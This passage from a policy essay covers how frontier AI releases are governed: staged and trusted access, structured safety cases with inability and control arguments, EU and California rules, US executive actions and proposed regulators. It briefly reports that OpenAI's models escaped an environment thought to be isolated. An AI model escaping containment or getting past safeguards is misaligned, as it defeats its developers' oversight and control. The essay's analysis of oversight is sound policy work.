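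Under trusted access, the choice of insiders matters. Anthropic used to make that choice itself through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did so through a similar scheme called Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, cites two people who said in July that the government had taken over the selection. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. A government may well choose more hospitals and fewer big customers than a company would, but it may also favour its political friends.

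Delaying the release of weights gives a developer time to see how people misuse the hosted version, but it doesn't show what they will do once they can remove the safeguards. The developer can learn part of this by removing the safeguards itself and testing the model. A sandbox is a better place for this test, but only if the model can't escape from it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that the company had thought was highly isolated.

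### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how an AI developer might write one about catastrophes:

1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the software and staff that monitor the models, and the setting in which it will operate.
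2. Replace the vague claim that there will be no catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who may retrain the model will follow the rules.
4. Divide the whole into smaller subsystems, such as one AI agent and the program that checks its output.
5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause any of these outcomes by itself.
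6. Show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause them together.

The developer can support the fifth and sixth steps with four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with its restrictions removed. In a control argument, the developer claims that it couldn't get past the existing safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have already earned people's trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in this order as models become more capable.

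Which of the four arguments a developer can make depends on the form of access. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model or remove its safeguards, so only an inability argument clearly still holds after the weights are published. The developer of a hosted model can also make a control argument. Altman committed to making one when he promised in September not to train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it.

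The number of users is also part of the setting. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may together put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. A safety case that holds for 10,000 vetted engineers may therefore fail for a billion people, even with the same model and safeguards. A developer that took safety cases seriously would have to write a new one each time it greatly widened access.

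Safety cases have a mixed record. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Clymer and colleagues cite the review and recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", as in a trial. They also want auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke a certificate if new evidence undermines it, which only works if somebody can still withdraw the model.

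A risk threshold that seems strict for one deployment can be far too loose for an industry. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that one deployment causes a catastrophe. If six companies each made four deployments a year at that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2.4% a year and 21% over ten years.

### The rules now in force

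Nobody in Europe or the United States has to submit a full safety case before releasing a chatbot. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and track and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies may sign a code of practice to show compliance. The code also requires monitoring after release and a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American company to sign. The number of users is one of the EU's criteria for deciding which models pose the greatest risks, but the EU doesn't require developers to add users in stages.

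California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers don't need the state's permission to release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That excludes most of the faults that wide release has revealed, including flattery. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI backed the law in August and asked the state to extend it to monitoring models during development.

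The American government has no comparable law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help. That help would reach some of the defenders Glasswing initially left out.

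This is a staged release in three steps, from government to trusted partners to the public. It covers only hacking, so a model dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology wouldn't qualify. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Yet within four weeks the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI limited another at its request. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies therefore face something close to licensing, and the public can't see what a model has to do to pass.

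On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed another voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the agreement says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. He also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, which is a reason to doubt that internal controls are enough.

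The agreement had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new dates. By 31 December each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start before there are any standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards.

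### Who could stop a release?

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a certain amount of computing power would need outside tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. He would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

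OpenAI now wants binding rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for national requirements based on what a model can do, limited to the handful of companies with the most capable systems. They would cover testing, outside assessment, security and incident reports. OpenAI also wants companies to be required to notify an organisation promptly if a model breaks into its systems and accesses its data.

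The two companies differ most over what happens when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan of early June can't block a deployment, whereas the government in Anthropic's plan can. In September Lehane went further and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He promised that OpenAI would stop when it couldn't make a system safe enough, but didn't say who could force it to stop if it disagreed.

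Three bills in Congress would settle this in favour of Amodei's approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | A federal centre and independent assessors | The company; the evaluator can't |
| Amodei's plan | A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises | The government, for four kinds of risk |
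| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government, but without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model first |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting Korzekwa's objections. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, so a company like Hugging Face would have a clearer legal claim.

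A power to block releases can also do harm. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, compared Amodei's plan to the DMV, the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Amodei told another critic that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down (Fortune, 2026). He takes the worry about delay more seriously in his essay, where he argues that drug regulators are too slow for the medicines AI will help to invent, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

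A regulator's independence may be harder to secure than its speed. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI already has a similar problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. A regulator that answers to politicians could block a safe model for political reasons or approve a dangerous one.

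Most of these plans also treat release as a single decision, in which a regulator either allows a model or forbids it. A drug regulator can let a company give a drug to 300 people and look at the results before permitting 3,000. An AI regulator with the same power could approve a model for 100,000 users, require a comparison group and decide about wider release later. That would let the developer learn from real use without exposing everybody at once.

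Congress may pass none of the bills. Trump opposes federal legislation, and the SAFE AI Act, the only bill with sponsors from both parties, is still a discussion draft. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model. Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, which is longer than GPT-5 had been out when the draft appeared.
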